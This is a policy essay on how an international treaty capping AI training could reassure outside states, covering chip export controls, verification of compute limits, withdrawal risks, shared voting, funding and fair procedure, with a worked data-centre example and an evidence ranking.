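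To be exempt from the ozone treaty's trade bans, an outsider had to make the treaty's cuts and apply the bans to other outsiders, according to the text published by UNEP. Self-reported data were enough for that treaty but would not be for AI, because a forbidden training run would not show up in trade statistics. To qualify under an AI treaty, an outsider would have to declare its large data centres, register its chips, admit inspectors and promise not to resell to states that did not qualify. It would be doing most of what a member does without having a vote, so the exemption would mainly suit governments that object more to signing than to complying. Taiwan, which may not be able to sign, is the obvious example.

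American chip rules have mostly sorted buyers by country. Under the October 2023 rules, officials would by default refuse licences for China and other states under American arms embargoes, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). They would by default approve licences for most other listed countries, unless the buyer's parent company was headquartered in an embargoed state, which the buyer could not change through good conduct.

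Washington has also used something closer to a conduct test. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the US Validated End User programme, which began in 2007 and initially covered China. Approved companies could receive certain dual-use goods without a licence for each shipment if they accepted monitoring and kept their promises about how the goods would be used. But in August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would end this status for the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, without accusing either company of breaking the terms. A conduct test will not reassure those subject to it if the supplier can cancel it at will.

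Founders who wanted every state to join would resist the test, because a state outside the treaty has less reason to sign if it can already buy chips. This loss matters less if the founders mainly want to prevent dangerous training, since a state that complies without joining is already doing what they want.

### Limiting the founders' own training

Members would accept the same cap on AI training that they asked of outsiders, and let inspectors check their compliance. Under that cap, a sponsor seeking containment would lose much of the lead it was trying to protect, which is why a similar step reduced suspicion so much in the earlier worked example.

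Checking such a cap is difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method that resembles a financial audit. A data centre records what its chips have done, inspectors re-run some of the recorded jobs, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. On the assumptions in MIRI's draft, a run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so its records would have to account for all but 0.3 percent of them.

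Inspectors might also restrict the cables, allowing fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only very slow ones to anything outside it. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join others in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. They also warn that most verification methods need years of research, though inspectors with enough access could often verify compliance without them. Ansari (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. A treaty would therefore depend on foreign inspectors inside American data centres in its first years.

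AI companies, their investors and officials who want an American lead would oppose this. A drafter might also want to spare the founders embarrassment. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected site, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Outsiders would trust a limit less if the founders could block checks on it.

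### Ending national controls when a state joins

Suppose China joined a treaty, stopped its largest training runs and admitted inspectors. The treaty would then allow members to sell it chips, but would not by itself remove existing American export controls. Nvidia would still need a licence, which Washington could refuse to grant. China would then have met its obligations and still be unable to buy the chips. Similarly, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still face the Australia Group's export controls.

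To prevent this, supplier states would have to promise to end their own controls on the listed chips for any state that joins and passes inspection. Of the seven rules, this one most directly addresses the fear of containment, because a state that sees the restrictions as containment expects them to continue even after it complies.

The promise would have to cover every legal means of denying access. American restrictions on China include performance limits for chips, blacklists of companies, the new rule on remote access, and controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. If the treaty removed only the performance limits, officials could still use a blacklist to stop the same shipment. The promise would also have to bind Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines.

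The treaty would also need a narrow security exception. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments restrict trade to protect their essential security interests. When China challenged the chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to judge questions of national security. A chip treaty that had the same exception and let each member decide when it applies would give China very little assurance.

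### Could Washington keep such a promise?

A president could make the promise alone and order BIS to carry it out, but the next president could reverse the order just as quickly. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which his predecessor had made without a Senate vote, and restored American sanctions, even though international inspectors had been reporting that Iran was complying.

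A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would be only slightly harder to abandon. When a treaty and an act of Congress conflict, American courts apply the more recent one, so a later Congress can override a treaty in domestic law. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as Trump did from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can bind its successors, so Washington would have a similar worry about China's promise to limit its training.

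Congress could still make the promise harder to break by passing a law in advance that ended the controls on the day a state qualified. It did something like this in 2000. Until then, China's access to normal American tariffs had depended on a yearly review, and Congress authorised the president to end the review once China joined the WTO. China joined in December 2001, and the review ended the following month. This is the best precedent for the promise, since Congress acted before China joined and the benefit arrived on time. But from 2018 the United States put new tariffs on most Chinese goods under a different law, so a promise has to cover more than one legal route.

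In late 2026 Congress was moving the other way. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, then impose American controls on the allies' companies. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had worked with lawmakers on the texts but had not endorsed them. If the bills became law, a president could no longer promise on his own authority to lift all the restrictions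 that kept chips from China.

Tiahrt (2026), a former congressman who opposes adding the bills, recalls in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that a 1998 law moved satellites onto the stricter munitions list, and that foreign manufacturers responded by building supply chains without American parts. In 2013 Congress let the president relax the rule but kept the ban on satellite exports to China. A control written into law can therefore last many years and, for China, survive a general reform.

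A promise to China would struggle to get enough votes in the Senate. The November elections left Democrats with a 56–44 majority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and a treaty needs 67 votes. Both parties were calling for tighter chip controls at the time. However, a Senate seriously considering a treaty to cap AI training would presumably fear AI much more than this one does, so the current Senate is a limited guide to how that one would vote.

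Other parts of the bargain could partly make up for the weakness in the law. The treaty could free a state from its own obligations if suppliers broke their promise, but the founders would then be threatening to permit training they consider dangerous. Members could also deliver chips in instalments, such as one batch for every six months of verified compliance, so that neither side had to do much of its part before the other did. China can already retaliate by withholding gallium and rare earths, which gives Washington a continuing reason to keep its word.

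### Chips that armed forces can use

A chip that runs a chatbot can also help an army select targets or search intercepted messages. A cap on training would not prevent this, because the army could run models that already exist. Inspectors could more easily tell whether a data centre was training a new model than what its existing models were doing. An American official could therefore believe that China was fully complying with the treaty and still have a sound reason to refuse it chips.

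The US government has not always treated that reason as decisive. Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, citing records released by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The chips may not have been delivered, and they were not Nvidia's best. But the government was evidently willing to release large numbers of chips with possible military uses when it saw an advantage in doing so.

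Civilian nuclear trade is a longer precedent for giving a rival conditional access to sensitive technology. The United States and China signed an agreement on it in 1985, but Congress blocked exports until the president certified that China was meeting conditions on proliferation. President Clinton did so in 1998, 13 years after the agreement, and China later bought American-designed reactors. That access did not remain secure, because the Trump administration tightened the controls again in 2018.

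A workable promise to supply chips would probably cover only declared, inspected civilian sites and let suppliers keep refusing military buyers. China would fear that suppliers could use this exception to refuse any Chinese company, since many American officials think any such company might have to help the armed forces. The treaty could require evidence against a named buyer before a supplier refuses it, and add that refusing one buyer must not reduce the total number of chips available to the country. American defence officials would object that the chips could then reach the army through another buyer. No drafter can both be certain that no Chinese soldier will use the chips and offer enough to persuade Beijing.

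### Join, stockpile and leave

The strongest objection to the promise is that suppliers could equip a rival they might otherwise have held back. A government could join, obey every rule for five years, buy hundreds of thousands of chips, train engineers to run them, and then withdraw. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

With AI, the last step could be very quick. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's cap in under three hours. A run 100 times larger, which Belfield described in 2024 as larger than any yet carried out, would take about 12 days. These figures assume that the chips work together efficiently, but even if the runs took several times longer, the other members would have little chance to respond. Better methods would also let a departing state do more each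 year with the same chips. A rival would be most tempted to leave when it expected a decisive advantage, which is also when its departure would do the most harm.

MIRI responds with a stricter rule for chipmaking equipment, which members can buy only with the Executive Council's consent. Scher and colleagues argue that AI chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory could supply a state with chips for many years after it left the treaty. The council may also limit yearly world production of AI chips so that nobody can build up a large reserve.

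The equipment rule is more even-handed between the founders than it first appears. It covers transfers within a country as well as between countries, so China could block the sale of an American machine to an American chip factory. Other members have no such veto, and a compliant middle power could wait indefinitely for machines. The rule also answers only part of the objection, because it keeps a leaver from making new chips, while the 12-day calculation uses chips it already has.

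For those, the draft relies on monitored sites, a year's notice before withdrawal, and possibly switches that would let the council disable chips remotely. A state planning a sudden break would not respect the notice period. If disabling chips requires consensus, as the council's other active decisions do, China and the United States could also each block the council from disabling their own chips, so the switches would work only against other states.

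Chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission would avoid that problem. Ansari describes a design in which small circuits spread across a chip count down a computing allowance, so a state that left the treaty would soon run out. He cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. These chips would also recreate the original fear, because whoever can cut off a state that leaves can also cut off a member that has done nothing wrong. The treaty could make renewal automatic unless an independent panel found a violation, but a state would still have to trust whoever controlled renewal. I see no design that fully protects both suppliers from a state that leaves and members from their suppliers.

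### Giving outsiders a say in the list

If China and non-aligned states could vote in the body that decides which chips to restrict and which buyers to refuse, Washington would find it harder to use the treaty for its own ends. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a weaker version, in which a multilateral council would set the rules and national agencies would issue the licences. An American agency could still refuse a Chinese buyer, so a vote on the list of restricted chips alone would not be enough.

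A treaty could adapt a voting rule from the ozone fund, dividing members into states that supply chips and states that mainly buy them. Adding a product or refusing a buyer would require a majority of each group, so neither could act alone. Under the American rule of November 2026, by contrast, the commerce secretary can add a country after consulting only other American officials, according to A&O Shearman.

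Shared decisions would be slower, and governments might trade votes to protect their friends. Intelligence agencies would hesitate to show a body that included China how they had discovered a smuggling route. Congress would probably resist too, since the AI Overwatch Act is meant to increase congressional control over chip exports. The Netherlands and Japan might be more willing, because they might prefer a vote in an international body to controls that Washington imposed on their companies. China could vote only after joining or during negotiations, so until then the rule would be a reassurance about the future.

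### Paying for computing power

A fund could buy chips for poorer members or pay for their access to a monitored data centre. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests starting with pilot projects in health care, farming advice and education, funded by development banks and others. The treaty's founders would have no reason to pay for this if they wanted to keep AI from other countries, so the offer makes containment a less plausible motive, at least towards poorer countries.

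The ozone fund began with up to $240 million for three years. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100 chip, $240 million would buy about 7,700 of them, leaving nothing for buildings or electricity. That could matter a great deal to a country with no AI computing of its own, but it would mean little to China or Saudi Arabia. Finance ministries in the richer member states would resist paying much more.

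Rented computing has a security advantage because a state cannot stockpile it or keep it after leaving the treaty. Governments that want to own their data centres would dislike renting for the same reason.

### Delaying the restrictions

A delay between signing the treaty and first denying chips to outsiders would give them time to join. It would also suggest that the founders cared more about gaining members than denying chips, since a government set on containment would prefer to start at once. The ozone treaty staggered its trade bans, and its 2016 amendment on HFCs delayed the bans on trading those chemicals until 2033. China and India both accepted the amendment in 2021, 12 years before those bans take effect, but they had other reasons to do so.

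A delay before chip restrictions take effect would encourage states outside the treaty to stockpile. Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity in foreign data centres before the November 2026 rule appeared, according to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal. Scher and colleagues also warn that bringing chips under monitoring in stages would give states more opportunity to hide some. Members could reduce the problem by limiting each outsider to its usual purchases during the delay and registering every chip. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years would oppose a delay even with these safeguards. China would gain almost nothing from a delay unless the existing American controls also eased, because it cannot freely buy the best chips now.

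### Notice, reasons, appeal and automatic lifting

Before restricting a state, the treaty body could tell it which condition it had failed and why, and give it time to reply. The state could appeal to an independent panel. Once inspectors confirmed compliance, the restriction would end automatically unless members voted to keep it. This automatic end matters most because it would prevent a single hostile founding member from prolonging the restriction by withholding consent.

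States now have to deal with rules like the November one, which BIS released three days before it took effect and opened to comment only afterwards. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre can need new permission for chips it already has if it starts using them to serve a large Chinese customer. When an earlier draft of such restrictions emerged in July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said clear and consistent policies were essential for the technology sector, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*.

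Fair procedure would delay the response to a real violation, so the treaty would need an emergency exception, which members might abuse. Intelligence agencies would again resist giving reasons. A right of appeal is also useful only while the appeals body has members. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled against some American tariffs on China. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges.

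### A middle power with a large data centre

Imagine a country outside a treaty that the United States and its allies founded without China. A local company owns a data centre with 20,000 H100s. It rents 3,000 of them to a Chinese AI company and the rest to local businesses, hospitals and universities. It replaces a quarter of its chips each year, which costs about $156 million at 2025 prices. Nobody in the country has trained a model above the treaty's cap.

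| Event | With none of the seven rules | With all seven |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty takes effect | Suppliers cancel the next 5,000 chips at once | The company may buy its usual 5,000 a year during the delay, and registers them |
| The country stays outside | Suppliers refuse it whatever it does | Suppliers sell if inspectors find that it keeps the limits |
| Inspectors suspect a violation | The founders decide in private | The government receives reasons and can appeal |
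| The country joins | The company may still need an American licence | National controls on the listed chips end after inspection |
| The country wants more computing power | It buys what it can | It can apply to the fund and vote on the rules |

Without any of the rules, the whole data centre would be out of date in about four years. Joining might not help, because American controls would remain. The Chinese tenant uses about four times as many chips as the remote-access rule allows without a licence. The government could reasonably conclude that a policy aimed at China was harming it, and order its next chips from Huawei.

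With all seven rules, the state would probably comply but might never join, because passing the conduct test would let it buy chips without its legislature having to approve a treaty. Founders who wanted it to join would have to give it other reasons, by reserving the fund, the vote and the guarantee against national controls for members.

None of the seven rules would solve the problem of the Chinese tenant while China remained outside the treaty. The tenant's 3,000 chips could reach the training cap in about four days, so inspectors would have to check its work continuously. If the tenant refused these checks, the country would have to evict it or lose its own supply, and Beijing might retaliate.

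### How good the evidence is

The rules below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that they affect what outsiders believe or do, not by how much they would matter for AI. A rule rests on analogy alone if nobody has shown that it changed outsiders' beliefs or behavior. The promise to end national controls addresses China's most serious doubt, but it ranks low because no arms or technology treaty described here has included one.

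| Rank | Rule | Best evidence | Main weakness | Analogy alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funded benefits | China and India moved towards joining the ozone treaty after members offered a fund | The money lowered costs and may not have changed suspicions; China needs it less now | No |
| 2 | Equal, verified limits | India accepted equal limits on chemical weapons and rejected unequal ones on nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons also mattered far more to India | No |
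| 3 | Test of conduct | Outsiders qualified under the ozone treaty; China and India extended carbon pricing under the EU levy | Both still complained, and other motives fit | No |
| 4 | Votes for China and non-aligned states | States objected less to trade bans they had helped to negotiate | The cases differ in many other ways | No |
| 5 | Notice, reasons, appeal and automatic lifting | A right of appeal made sanctions more acceptable in Poland | It made little difference in Hungary or Bulgaria, and nobody tested automatic lifting | No, except for automatic lifting |
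| 6 | End of national controls on joining | The 2000 law on China's tariffs, and theories of coercion | Tariffs are not military technology, and later tariffs undercut the benefit | Yes |
| 7 | Delay | The ozone treaty's staggered dates | Nobody has separated their effect from the treaty's other terms, and buyers can stockpile | Yes |
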